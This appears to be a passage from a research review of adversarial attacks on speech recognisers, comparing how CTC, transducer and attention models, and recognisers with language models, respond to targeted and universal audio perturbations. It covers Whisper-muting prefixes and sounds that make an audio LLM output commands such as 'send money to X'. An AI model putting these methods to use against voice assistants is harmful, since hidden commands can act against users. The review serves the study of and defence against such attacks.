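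| Type of encoder | CTC | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| Conformer | 37.2 dB | 32.7 dB |
| Convolutional (Citrinet for CTC, ContextNet for the transducer) | 28.3 dB | 29.9 dB |

The attack needed more noise against the transducer than against the CTC model when both used a Conformer encoder, but slightly less when both used convolutional encoders. The convolutional comparison is less direct because Citrinet and ContextNet are different networks. The task is also easier than a normal targeted attack because the wanted words are already in the recording and the attacker only has to suppress the others. When the recording contained only the unwanted command, Carlini and Wagner's attack made the Conformer CTC model output the wanted command in only 44% of cases, at 15.8 dB.

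Attacks that aim only to cause errors can do more damage to an attention model than to a CTC model. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), the attention model Whisper had a word error rate of 38.5% under PGD, compared with 10.1% for the CTC model wav2vec 2.0, although the two also differ in training data and front ends.

Part of the reason may be that an attention model, unlike a CTC model, isn't limited to one symbol per frame. It can keep adding words, and each extra word raises the error rate. In an extreme case from Żelasko and colleagues' results, the one-step attack at a limit of 0.2 gave Espresso without label smoothing a word error rate of 485.7%, which means the model inserted at least 3.8 words for every word spoken. DeepSpeech 2 reached only 99.8% under the same attack. The extra words help an attacker who wants a useless transcript,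 but not one who wants a particular sentence, because that attacker also has to make the decoder stop at the right word.

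## One fixed sound against attention, transducer and CTC models

A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that has to work on speech the attacker has never heard. An attacker who computes a new sound for each recording can put the noise where that recording is hardest to change, but a fixed sound has to exploit something the recogniser does with every recording. In attention models, the main weakness is how they decide that a transcript is finished. CTC models were usually the easier target in matched comparisons when the attacker tailored the sound to the recording, but they are much harder to control with one fixed sound.

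### Three models around one encoder design

Lu and colleagues, at Google, attacked one model of each end-to-end design. All three use the same small 16-layer Conformer encoder. The CTC model adds a single linear layer, and the transducer adds an LSTM prediction network. The attention model uses the same LSTM design as the transducer but connects it to the encoder vectors through attention. The team trained all three on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks. On the clean test set, the word error rate was 4.9% for the attention model, 2.6% for the transducer and 3.6% for the CTC model.

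For each model and target text, they computed one four-second sound by minimising the total loss over LibriSpeech's 281,241 training recordings, and tested it on recordings it had not been trained on. In the additive attack, they mixed it into the first four seconds of the recording and left the rest clean. In the prefix attack, they played the whole sound before the recording and did not touch the speech at all. These are the success rates on the 2,620 recordings of the clean test set:

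| Target | Model | Sound added to the speech | Sound placed before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | Attention | 98.74% | 99.92% |
| "thank you" | Transducer | 1.85% | 35.65% |
| "thank you" | CTC | 0% | 0% |
| Empty transcript | Attention | 99.35% | 99.54% |
| Empty transcript | Transducer | 14.66% | 41.18% |
| Empty transcript | CTC | 3.28% | 1.26% |

The results on LibriSpeech's harder test set follow the same pattern. The prefix made the CTC model output "thank you" for two of the set's 2,939 recordings (0.07%).

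Lu and colleagues did not try to hide the sound, and in most tests they let it use the full 16-bit audio range. The loudness their optimiser reached may therefore be well above the quietest that would work, but the differences between models are still large. The prefix that silenced the attention model almost every time had a peak-level distortion of −30.86 dB, or about 3% of the speech's peak. The transducer's prefix was at −3.51 dB, or 67%. Limiting it to −12.25 dB cut its success rate from 41.18% to 28.63%, and at −18.25 dB the rate fell to 3.32%. Even that last prefix peaked about four times as high as the attention model's.

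The sound had to be much louder when it was added to the speech. For "thank you", the sound that worked on the attention model peaked almost as high as the speech. For the transducer and CTC models, it peaked twice as high, at the limit of the audio format, and still nearly always failed.

### An attention model can stop early

Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one attacked recording. The weights stayed on the first frames, where the added sound was. The model quickly emitted the target and the end symbol and ignored the rest of the speech.

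An attention model can do this because it does not have to produce an output for every frame. If "thank" and "you" are one symbol each, the attacker only has to make the model choose three symbols: "thank", "you" and the end symbol. That number stays the same whether the speaker talks for ten seconds or a minute.

The advantage shrinks as the target gets longer, since each extra word adds choices. Lu and colleagues tried several targets with a prefix on the attention model:

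| Target | Words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 1 | 99.77% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.69% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.87% |
| The same line continued to "that is the question" | 10 | 1.57% |
| A sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

Rare words also seem to make a target harder, as "carpe diem" needed a much louder prefix than "thank you" and still failed more often. Using a fixed sound makes an attack much less effective, as the comparison with Lingvo, also an attention model, shows. Qin and colleagues forced whole audiobook sentences on Lingvo every time, but they computed a new perturbation for each recording. Lu and colleagues computed an additive sound for a single recording, with an empty transcript as the target. When they applied it to other recordings, it worked on only 0.7% of the clean test set on average.

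Some of the weakness may be specific to this attention model. Four seconds of silence before each recording raised its word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9%. The transducer's rate rose from 2.6% to 4.5%, and the CTC model's stayed at 3.6%. The attention model had trouble with a delayed start even without an attack, perhaps because few of its training recordings began with a long silence. Training it on recordings with pauses at the start might make a prefix attack harder. But silence alone left most words correct, while the computed prefix replaced almost every transcript. The additive attack, which did not delay the speech, also nearly always succeeded.

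### Muting Whisper

Whisper is a better test of whether early stopping is just a fault of a small model that handles silence badly. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a fixed sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing when added to the start of a recording. Before it produces any text, Whisper's decoder receives a marker for the start of the transcript and, in multilingual versions, markers for the language and the task. The attack uses many training recordings to find the sound that maximises the probability that the next symbol is the end symbol. The transcript is empty if the decoder picks that symbol first, so the attack has to control only one prediction.

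Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second prefix for each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium, with no sample allowed to exceed 2% of full scale. On LibriSpeech recordings that they had not used to compute the prefixes, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same kind had no effect, so Whisper can tolerate an ordinary short noise before speech and still be very vulnerable to one computed to attack it.

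The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual tiny model, the recordings where it failed, only about a dozen, had transcripts averaging 75 words without the attack, compared with 18 words for the rest. For the medium model, the averages were 43 and 17 words. Many of these failures were partial successes, because the prefix still cut the average transcript to 11 words for the tiny model and 25 for the medium model. Nearly all the changes were deletions, so the model was still transcribing the speech but leaving much of it out.

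Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first output responded to small changes in the prefix and in the speech. In successful attacks on the tiny model, the average gradient was 835 for the prefix and 4.8 for the speech, compared with 101 and 192 in failed attacks. The attack works when the prefix dominates the decoder's first output, which fits the attention weights that Lu and colleagues plotted. A long stretch of speech may give the decoder more to attend to besides the prefix.

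The effect also depends on the decoder's instructions, so the prefix is not a general "stop" signal. Raina and colleagues tried the same prefixes on French, German, Russian and Korean speech, with Whisper set to translate into English. The tiny model still output nothing for at least 94% of recordings, but the medium model did so for only 10.5% to 50.7%, depending on the language. Both the task and the language of the speech had changed, so the test does not show which mattered more.

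### Frames that the sound does not reach

CTC models and transducers can't skip the audio that follows the attacker's sound. If the attacker mixes a four-second sound into the start of a ten-second recording, the attack succeeds only if the model also outputs nothing for the last six seconds of clean speech.

Lu and colleagues checked this on the transducer, with an empty transcript as the target. The additive attack's success rate fell sharply once the recording was longer than the sound. The prefix attack's success rate was about the same for short and long recordings.

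The additive comparison is therefore partly a test of the sound's length. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for speech recognisers, gives the clean test set's length as 5.4 hours, an average of 7.4 seconds per recording and nearly twice the length of the sound. The training recordings are longer, at about 12.3 seconds on average. So for most of the audio used to compute the sound, the attacker was trying to silence speech that the sound did not overlap. This makes little difference to an attention model that stops after the first few symbols, but it could make the task close to impossible for CTC and transducer models.

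It might also explain why the additive attack never made the CTC model output "thank you", even on recordings short enough for the sound to cover completely. A sound with twice the peak of the speech should have a good chance of drowning out the speech in those recordings. But the sound was optimised to minimise the total loss over mostly long recordings, and the best compromise for those may work badly on short ones. Repeating the sound until the speaker stops would be a fairer test of the additive attack, since attacks tailored to one recording can already change every sample.

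### Why a prefix works on some transducers' transcripts

The prefix results are harder to explain, because a prefix does not overlap the speech. The CTC model may have resisted the prefix because it moves through the frames in order, or because it assumes that its outputs are independent. The transducer helps to separate these causes, because it also moves through the frames in order but, as *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) notes, does not assume independence. It resisted less well than the CTC model and output "thank you" for more than a third of the recordings, which suggests that moving through the frames in order is not enough to stop a prefix.

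Lu and colleagues suggest that the prefix puts the transducer's recurrent network into a bad state and disrupts its alignment. This is plausible for "thank you". In the standard transducer, the prediction network changes state only when the model emits a non-blank symbol, so after "thank you" the state stays the same for as long as the model keeps producing blanks. If that state makes a blank likely enough, the model can go through the whole recording without transcribing any of it.

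But a bad state can't fully explain the results for the empty transcript, where the prefix worked even more often. If the model has emitted no symbols, its prediction network is still in the state in which it starts every recording, so when the speaker's first word arrives, the network supplies the same information as it would without an attack. The only other input in this design is the encoder vector, so the prefix must have made the model choose blanks by changing the encoder vectors for the speech that came after it.

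The prediction network might still help the attack once the first word has gone missing. A transducer rarely reaches the middle of a sentence during training without having emitted anything, so training teaches it little about that situation. It could keep producing blanks because the situation is unfamiliar. But the additive results suggest that this effect is limited. When the sound ended and clean speech followed, the transducer usually produced some text, even though the attack had been computed to keep it silent.

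### Does independence protect the CTC model?

Lu and colleagues argue that the CTC model resists prefixes because it assumes that outputs are independent. This assumption does remove one way for a prefix to affect later text, since the words the prefix forces the model to output don't change the probabilities of the words that follow.

However, the outputs are independent only once the encoder vectors are given. With a prefix p before the speech x, the probability of an alignment is

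P(alignment | p, x) = Π (over frames t) P(aₜ | hₜ(p, x))

Each encoder vector hₜ can depend on the prefix and on all the speech, because a Conformer's self-attention layers let each frame use information from every other frame in the recording. The CTC formula would still hold if a prefix changed every later vector so that the blank became the most likely symbol. The transducer has the same encoder design, and its results suggest that a prefix can influence later vectors at least to some extent.

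Independence makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The prefix has to suppress the speaker's words all the way to the end, and it can do so only through the encoder. The CTC and transducer encoders have the same design but were trained with different losses, so the CTC encoder may also learn to depend less on distant sounds. The CTC model's unchanged error rate after four seconds of silence is consistent with this, though silence is a much weaker test than a sound computed to cause errors.

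The success rate counts only empty transcripts, so it doesn't measure how much speech the attack removed from the others. A prefix that suppressed each word independently with a probability of 80% would remove most of a twenty-word sentence, but it would remove every word only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). A success rate of 1.26% could therefore come from a prefix that deletes most of the speech, or from one that deletes almost none except in a few easy recordings. Raina and colleagues counted the words left in Whisper's transcripts, and the same count for the CTC model would distinguish these two cases.

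The same paper also shows that a fixed sound can badly disrupt the CTC model. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) had introduced an attack on DeepSpeech that adds one sound to different recordings, aiming only to make the transcripts wrong. Lu and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on their three models. With the sound added, the word error rate on the clean test set was 106.1% for the CTC model, 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for the attention model. This order of vulnerability is the reverse of the one they found for attacks that aim to produce a chosen transcript.

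The CTC figure is striking because a four-second sound can overlap at most 54% of the test audio. If words are spread evenly and the model got every word under the sound wrong but transcribed the clean parts correctly, it would also have had to insert about one extra word for every two spoken. Alternatively, the sound may have damaged the transcript of speech it did not overlap, which would mean that its effect spread through the encoder. Lu and colleagues do not break down the CTC model's errors, so either explanation is possible.

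The paper concludes that targeted universal attacks exist for attention models and transducers but not for CTC models. One small network and a few targets are too little evidence for that conclusion. Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, and other researchers have reported universal perturbations that force a chosen phrase on CTC models. The experiment does show that the same general method worked easily on the attention model and almost never on the CTC model.

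### Adding a phrase or replacing the transcript

In GhostPrefix, Liu and colleagues separated two goals that Lu and colleagues had combined: inserting a phrase at the start of the transcript while leaving the rest correct, and replacing the whole transcript. Liu's group tested prefixes on 13 models: three versions of wav2vec 2.0, six of Whisper, and four from the Omnilingual ASR family, two with a CTC layer and two with a language model as the decoder.

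To insert "Give me a wrong answer", they trained each prefix on a target made up of this phrase and the model's own transcript of the clean speech. Most of the prefixes lasted one second. Replacing the transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com" took two or three seconds on Whisper and 1.75 seconds on the Omnilingual models. The remaining word errors in this table compare the rest of the transcript with what the model produced without an attack:

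| Models | Phrase inserted | Word errors in the rest | Whole transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 94.2–99.9% | 1.1–4.4% | Not reported |
| Omnilingual, CTC | 99.6–99.8% | 2.2–3.9% | Not reported |
| Omnilingual, language model | 99.9–100% | 2.0–2.1% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Whisper | 92.1–99.7% | 10.3–20.8% | 83.9–99.6% |

A CTC model is therefore quite easy to control with a fixed sound if the attacker only wants to add words. The prefix has its own frames, and the attacker can make the CTC layer turn them into the phrase. The speaker's frames can then produce their usual text, because CTC does not condition each output on earlier outputs and so the inserted words do not disturb the words that follow.

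The two versions of the Omnilingual model offer the closest to a matched comparison here, because they use the same kind of encoder. Inserting a phrase worked almost every time on both, with few errors in the rest of the transcript. Producing one symbol after another therefore does not seem to lead inevitably to the larger number of errors in Whisper's transcripts.

A CTC model needs enough frames to hold the phrase. "Give me a wrong answer" has 22 characters including spaces, and wav2vec 2.0 produces about 50 encoder vectors per second. A quarter of a second provides only about 12 frames, so the phrase can't fit unless it spills over into the speaker's part of the recording. At that length, the attack never worked on either of the two wav2vec models that Liu and colleagues tested. At half a second, with about 25 frames, it worked 7.6% of the time on one and 89.6% on the other. Whisper has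 no such limit, but the shortest prefixes rarely worked on it either. On its base version, the attack succeeded 0.24% of the time at a quarter of a second and 45.5% at half a second.

The missing CTC results would test Lu and colleagues' main finding on newer models. Liu and colleagues trained 29 prefixes. Thirteen insert a phrase, one for each model. Eight replace the transcript and eight cause arbitrary errors, and all sixteen are for Whisper or the Omnilingual models with a language model. Liu and colleagues do not explain why they left the CTC models out of these two attacks, though they name CTC loss as the loss for both inserting and replacing text on them.

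The paper's explanation of how replacement works suggests why the researchers may not have expected it to succeed on CTC models. The prefix makes the decoder emit the target and then the end symbol, after which the model outputs nothing for the speaker's words. A CTC model has no end symbol, and the researchers also say that CTC limits the influence of a short sound to its own part of the recording. These reasons come from the design of CTC, and the paper does not report a failed attempt. The claim that the method works across designs holds for inserting a phrase but is untested for replacing a transcript on CTC models.

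Whisper's first symbol was the hardest to control, so Liu and colleagues gave it extra weight in the loss when they computed the replacement prefixes. The attack on Lingvo had a similar problem, where a wrong first symbol could ruin an otherwise promising attack. The problem is worse with a fixed prefix because the attacker can't keep adjusting the sound until it works on a particular recording.

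One defence they discuss but do not test is to run a CTC output alongside the attention decoder and reject the recording if the two disagree. A prefix that makes the attention decoder stop early would then have to silence the CTC output as well. Das and Chau advised ignoring the CTC output when producing transcripts because attacks tailored to one recording could control it so easily. This defence would instead use it only as a check, which might help against a fixed prefix without using the CTC output to produce the transcript. An attacker who knew about the check could still try to fool both outputs.

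### Other evidence on transducers

There is much less evidence on transducers than on the other two end-to-end designs, though they are popular for live transcription. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* left them to future work because the SpeechBrain toolkit offered no pretrained transducer and training one would have taken a lot of computing power.

Fang and colleagues' attacks on two transducers always succeeded, but they only had to suppress one of two spoken commands. There seems to be no other published white-box attack from 2022 to 2026 that computes a separate sound for each recording to make a transducer output a chosen sentence.

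The closest substitute comes from a team at Amazon. Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, tried to make three recognisers output "open the door" without access to their weights. One attack evolved the noise by trial and error, and the other estimated gradients from the model's answers. Each could query the model up to 10,000 times. The table shows how often they failed:

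| Recogniser | Evolved noise | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer with an LSTM encoder | 6.76% | 24.76% |
| Conformer | 8.79% | 25.76% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 6.39% | 23.39% |

The transducer was about as easy to attack as the attention and CTC models, though the encoders differ, which could hide a small effect of the output design. The success rates are surprisingly high for attacks without gradients, given that Taori and colleagues reached two-word targets on DeepSpeech only 35% of the time. Yang and colleagues allowed fairly loud noise, at an SNR of 10 dB, which may explain some of the difference. An attacker with the weights should be able to do at least as well, but these results do not show how quiet a white-box attack on a transducer could be.

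Shah and colleagues provide a closer comparison between a transducer and a CTC model for attacks that only cause errors. They attacked both versions of Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser with 1.1 billion parameters, at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB. Noise computed separately for each recording added 69.1 percentage points to the transducer's word error rate and 71.2 to the CTC model's. One fixed sound added only 10.9 and 8.4 points, respectively. The differences between the two designs are small, and which one does worse depends on the attack. These figures are averages from the paper's main results. It is unclear exactly which recordings they cover, because the appendix that lists results for each dataset leaves the corresponding entries blank for both models.

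## The same recogniser with and without a language model

The comparisons so far have been between different trained networks. A developer can also keep the same network and add a language model. In the cleanest published test, this helped the attacker, even though language models favour likely sentences and might be expected to hinder an attacker whose chosen sentence is unlikely.

### Where the language model comes in

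In beam search, the recogniser can add the language model's score each time it extends a partial transcript. An unlikely word can then push a candidate out of the beam before the sentence is complete. Alternatively, the beam search can use the network alone to produce a list of complete candidates, which the language model re-ranks. A hybrid such as Kaldi has a language model built into its graph, so the attacks on Kaldi described earlier all had to overcome one.

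In each case the recogniser looks for the text with the highest combined score:

combined score = log P(text | audio) + w × log P(text)

The network supplies the first term and the language model the second. In a hybrid, the score of the best path through the states replaces the first term. The developer chooses the weight w, usually by trying values on ordinary speech.

Suppose w is 0.5 and an attack has reached this point (the numbers are invented):

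| | Network | Language model | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −4 | −30 | −19 |
| Rival | −6 | −20 | −16 |

The network prefers the target by 2, but the rival wins by 3 once the language model has its say. For the target to win, its lead in the network's score must be greater than

w × (language model score of the rival − language model score of the target) = 0.5 × 10 = 5

With natural logarithms, a lead of 2 means that the network gives the target about 7 times the rival's probability, and a lead of 5 means about 148 times. Spread over a target of 30 symbols, the increase from 2 to 5 is small, at 0.1 per symbol, which is a gain of about 10% in each symbol's probability relative to the rival. A target with more than 99.4% of the network's probability leads every rival by more than 5. It would win the final comparison here, though a beam search that uses the language model at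 every step might still drop it partway through.

The language model can also help the attacker. If it gave the target −18 instead of −30, the required lead would be −1, and the target could win even if the network scored the rival slightly higher. This may happen often, because the last rival left in an attack can be a garbled version of the target rather than what the speaker said, and a language model scores garbled text much lower than the target.

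A language model should therefore make odd target sentences harder to produce, while fluent ones should be no harder and may even be easier. It raises the margin an attacker needs for an odd sentence but doesn't rule out the attack.

### Two attention models that differ in more than the language model

For DistriBlock, Pizarro and colleagues attacked two English attention models with LSTM decoders, one with a language model and one without. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings of up to five seconds, with other LibriSpeech sentences as targets:

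| | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 98% |
| Target WER | 1.09% | 1.19% |
| Segmental SNR | 14.9 dB | 17.5 dB |
| Peak-level distortion | −33.3 dB | −36.5 dB |
| Word pieces in the vocabulary | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary WER on the full test set | 4.24% | 2.91% |

The attack succeeded equally often with and without the language model, and the noise was slightly quieter with it. The masking attack gave the same success rates and a similar gap in segmental SNR, 17.8 dB with the language model against 15.1 dB without. This fits the prediction for fluent targets.

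This is weak evidence, though, because the two networks were trained separately and split words into different numbers of pieces. Examples made for one had a target WER of more than 100% on the other. Results from Pizzi and colleagues suggest how much such differences can matter. Their two recurrent attention models both had a language model, but differed in their word pieces and in the type of language model. They had segmental SNRs of 9.3 and 19.4 dB, a gap of 10 dB, which is about four times the gap in DistriBlock.

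Pizarro and colleagues also don't say whether the attack's gradient took the language model into account. It probably didn't, because their attack code came from *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, which attacked attention models through the cross-entropy loss alone and used no external language model.

The omission does not change which edits to the recording raise the target's combined score, because the language model's score for a fixed target depends only on the text and so has zero gradient with respect to the audio. This no longer holds if the recogniser rescales the combined scores into probabilities at every step, or if the loss compares the target with rival transcripts. The language model matters when the attack checks the transcript, because the result determines whether the attack can reduce the noise or must keep raising the target's score.

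In the same comparison, the system with the language model made fewer errors under background noise but had no advantage against PGD. With background noise added to the recordings, the word error rate was 8.46% without the language model and 5.68% with it. Under PGD at 25 dB, with noise computed only to cause errors, the rate was 95% without the language model and 100% with it.

### The same network and the same recordings

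Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They made one set of altered recordings and transcribed it with nine CTC recognisers, each with and without an n-gram language model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it. Each recogniser used the same network and audio both times, so any difference between the two results must come from the language model and the search that uses it.

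They started from 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target of similar length from another part of LibriSpeech. They ran 10,000 attack steps on the combined loss of two networks, wav2vec 2.0 and the similar HuBERT, and used a third network to choose the best result. The average SNR was 30 dB. They attacked the other six recognisers by transfer from networks whose weights the attacker knew.

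The measure of success here is one minus the target WER. These are the results for five of the nine recognisers:

| Recogniser | Ordinary WER, without and with language model | Attack success, without | Attack success, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, used to compute the attack | 2.2%, 2.0% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| HuBERT large, used to compute the attack | 2.1%, 1.9% | 77.3% | 87.2% |
| HuBERT extra large | 2.0%, 1.8% | 63.9% | 80.9% |
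| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.2%, 3.4% | 41.8% | 53.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, pretrained on less speech | 2.8%, 2.3% | 41.4% | 50.7% |

The language model helped the attacker on all nine, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Olivier and colleagues conclude that language models are "more of a liability than a defense" against attacks. They attribute this to the targets being sound English sentences, which let the language model correct mistakes the attack had left.

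One of the targets was "what can this mean she said to herself". If the attack only gets the network to output "what can this meen she sed to herself", a language model can easily correct the two misspelled words.

Adding a language model to the extra-large HuBERT model helped the attacker much more than the speaker. On ordinary speech it removed only 0.2 errors per hundred words, because there were few errors to correct. On the attacked recordings it raised the attacker's success by 17 points, probably because many of the target's words were already nearly right.

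The language model did not recover what the speaker had said either. With it, all nine recognisers still had a word error rate of at least 100% against the true sentence. The attack had apparently moved the network's output so far from the original sentence that the language model was mostly choosing between versions of the target.

These results come from a single noise level, at which many transcripts were still partly wrong. An attacker with the recogniser's weights could continue the attack until the transcript was exactly right, and the benefit of the language model would then presumably be quieter noise. The scores also count words, so they don't show how many more complete sentences the attacker gained. All nine recognisers are CTC models, which benefit most from a language model, so the effect on an attention model may be smaller.

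### Odd targets and re-ranking

There is much less evidence for the other half of the prediction, that odd targets should become harder. Olivier and colleagues' 13 possible targets range from "so you are not a grave digger then" to a long sentence about burial in the Vaugirard, a cemetery in Paris. The language model may well have made the plain sentences easier targets and the one full of rare words a harder one, but the published rates average over all of them. Das and Chau used mock Latin but had no fluent targets to compare it with. The gap between "carpe diem" and "thank you" in Lu and colleagues' prefix attack could come from how the two phrases sound as well as how common they are.

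A direct test could use the same words in two orders, such as "open the front door" and "door front the open". Since the two commands are also the same length, an n-gram language model would be the main reason for any extra difficulty with the second one on a CTC model. Repeating the attack with the language model weight w at zero and then at higher values would show how many more decibels of noise the attacker needs after each increase. No study seems to have done this, so there is no good estimate of how much a language model protects against an odd command.

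There also seems to be no published test of re-ranking on its own. It might protect less than a language model inside the beam search, because it can only choose from the list it receives. Suppose an attack leaves these four candidates: "open the front door", "open the front dour", "open a front door" and "open the fronted door". The speaker's real sentence isn't among them, so re-ranking can't restore it, however heavily the language model is weighted, and the most fluent candidate is the one the attacker wants. Re-ranking could undo a weaker attack that left the real sentence on the list, especially if the attacker's target was an odd sentence. A language model used during the search has more chances to keep the speaker's words among the candidates, but it can equally keep a fluent target there.

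### When the decoder is a large language model

Some newer recognisers feed the encoder's vectors into a pretrained large language model as part of its prompt, and the language model then generates the transcript. These systems have no separate language model score or weight w, because P(text | audio) already reflects how plausible the text is. Removing the language model would remove the decoder, so the comparison in this section isn't possible for them. Unless the system rounds the encoder's vectors to a fixed set of tokens, the gradient also runs through the language model, which helps the attacker adjust the audio to suit the probabilities the language model assigns at each step.

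In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a language model of about seven billion parameters. They computed sounds of two or four seconds that made it output "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". They limited the sounds' peaks to 1% or 10% of full scale. The loss was the target's perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per symbol, and each attack ran for 5,000 steps. They sampled the model's output with ten random seeds for each of the 12 combinations of target, length and loudness, and it matched the target exactly every time.

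Sampling picks each symbol at random according to its probability, so ten exact matches out of ten suggest that the target had most of the probability. The targets are fluent English, but they are a user's words and would be strange coming from an assistant. A large language model's learned probabilities therefore don't seem to stop a white-box attack.

But this task was easier than those in the attacks on other recognisers. The sound was played on its own, so the target did not have to displace any speech, and the text prompt was empty, so the model had not been told to transcribe anything. When Sadasivan and colleagues did ask for transcripts of real speech, they tried only to cause errors, using one fixed noise for all recordings. With that noise at 1% of full scale, the transcripts differed from those of the clean recordings by 28% of words, compared with 21% for random noise.

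An attacker may not need the language model's weights. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a targeted attack that uses gradients from the audio encoder alone. It argues that many systems reuse an open encoder such as Whisper's, while the language model and its instructions stay secret.

No one seems to have taken ordinary speech recordings and computed a separate perturbation for each to make a recogniser built on a pretrained large language model transcribe a chosen sentence, whether fluent or odd. Two studies from late 2026 come close. Liu and colleagues replaced whole transcripts on the Omnilingual models that use a language model as the decoder, but they class these with ordinary attention models. They list recognisers built on a pretrained large language model as a separate family, and none of their 13 models belongs to it. Zhang, Mi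 and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked recognisers of that family, including Qwen3-ASR, with noise computed on other encoders. Their attack has no target sentence and instead pushes the encoder's output away from its normal values.

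## Changing how sound is turned into features

Developers can change only the front end and leave the network and the search as they are. In early 2018 some researchers thought that an ordinary front end already protected recognisers from gradient attacks. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through the steps that produce a spectrogram and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the compact features that DeepSpeech reads. Developers had never needed that gradient, because training changes the network's weights and not the features. Alzantot and colleagues therefore evolved their noise by trial and error. On a small network that recognises ten spoken words, they got one word recognised as another 87% of the time.

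Carlini and Wagner traced the gradient through DeepSpeech's front end, which turns sound into features, and in the same year Schönherr and colleagues did the same for Kaldi's. Every step in these front ends is either a weighted sum or a smooth function, so the chain rule applies to them just as it does to the layers of a network.

### The derivative of each step

The Kaldi front end that Schönherr and colleagues attacked has four steps. For one frame of N samples, x(0) to x(N−1), with k numbering the frequencies, they are:

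| Step | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Window | v(n) = w(n) × x(n) | w(n) |
| Fourier transform | X(k) = Σₙ v(n) × e^(−2πikn/N) | e^(−2πikn/N) |
| Squared magnitude | P(k) = a² + b² | 2a and 2b |
| Logarithm | feature(k) = log P(k) | 1/P(k) |

The window multiplies each sample by a fixed weight, and the Fourier transform adds up the results with fixed coefficients, so the derivatives of these steps are those weights and coefficients. The transform gives a complex number with real part a and imaginary part b. The squared magnitude has no ordinary derivative with respect to a complex number, so Schönherr and colleagues take separate derivatives with respect to a and b.

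Multiplying the four derivatives gives the effect of one sample on one feature:

∂feature(k)/∂x(n) = w(n) × 2(a cos θ − b sin θ) / P(k), where θ = 2πkn/N

Schönherr and colleagues made the feature extraction steps the first layers of the network, so an attacker can compute the gradient directly with respect to the audio samples. Alzantot and colleagues had suggested altering the features and converting them back into sound, but with this gradient the attacker can skip that conversion.

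The logarithm makes the features very sensitive to changes in quiet parts of the recording, because its derivative is one over the power. Suppose the sound has an amplitude of 100 at one frequency and 1 at another, which is 40 dB quieter. The logarithm's derivative is 10,000 times larger at the quiet frequency, but the derivative of the squaring step, which turns amplitude into power, is 100 times smaller there. The quiet feature is therefore about 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the audio. If an attacker raises both amplitudes by 1, the quiet feature rises by 1.39 and the loud one by 0.02.

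A sound far too weak to alter a loud vowel can therefore change the features of a pause, or of a band where the speech has little energy. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) similarly notes that, in systems that identify speakers, a small change to a voice recording can become a large change in its features. This sensitivity falls as the quiet amplitude grows. Doubling the amplitude from 1 to 2 halves the slope, which is one reason for an attacker to take many small steps instead of a single large one.

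Filterbank features add up the energy over neighbouring frequencies before taking the logarithm. A quiet frequency beside a loud one then has much less effect on the feature, but a band that is quiet throughout remains sensitive to small changes. MFCCs add a cosine transform after the logarithm. The filterbank and the cosine transform are both weighted sums, so neither blocks the gradient.

### Models that read the raw waveform

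Some recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, replace fixed feature extraction with trained convolutional layers that process the audio samples directly, so the attacker needs no special code for the front end. Published results don't show that this makes such models easier to attack. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, the targeted attack needed slightly louder noise on wav2vec 2.0 than on the Transformers that take filterbank features as input. The models also differ in size, and only wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained on speech without transcripts, so the front end may have nothing to do with the difference.

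Results from attacks that only cause errors support the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues found wav2vec models more robust than Whisper, Canary and Parakeet to noise computed for each recording, although those three were the most robust to ordinary noise. Most of the wav2vec models were considerably more robust on TED talks than on LibriSpeech's audiobooks, while Whisper and Canary were more robust on the audiobooks.

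Only one study seems to have changed the front end while keeping the rest of the recogniser nearly the same. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained small networks of about 250,000 weights to recognise the spoken digits one to nine. Five copies used MFCCs and five used trainable layers instead, and both versions averaged 95% accuracy. The researchers then computed targeted examples on each copy and tested them on the other four of the same version. The examples produced the attacker's chosen digit on another copy 42% of the time with MFCCs and 60% of the time without them. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the difference to MFCCs smoothing the features and removing fine detail. Replacing the recurrent layer had a larger effect, raising the rate from 42% to 88%.

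This experiment measures how well an attack carries over to a network the attacker has not seen. It doesn't show which front end is harder to attack when the attacker knows all the weights, because the researchers kept only examples that already fooled the original network with a confidence above 0.99, and they set no limit on loudness. When they tried similar changes on DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0%. No published study seems to have measured how much noise a white-box attack needs against otherwise identical recognisers with fixed and learned features.

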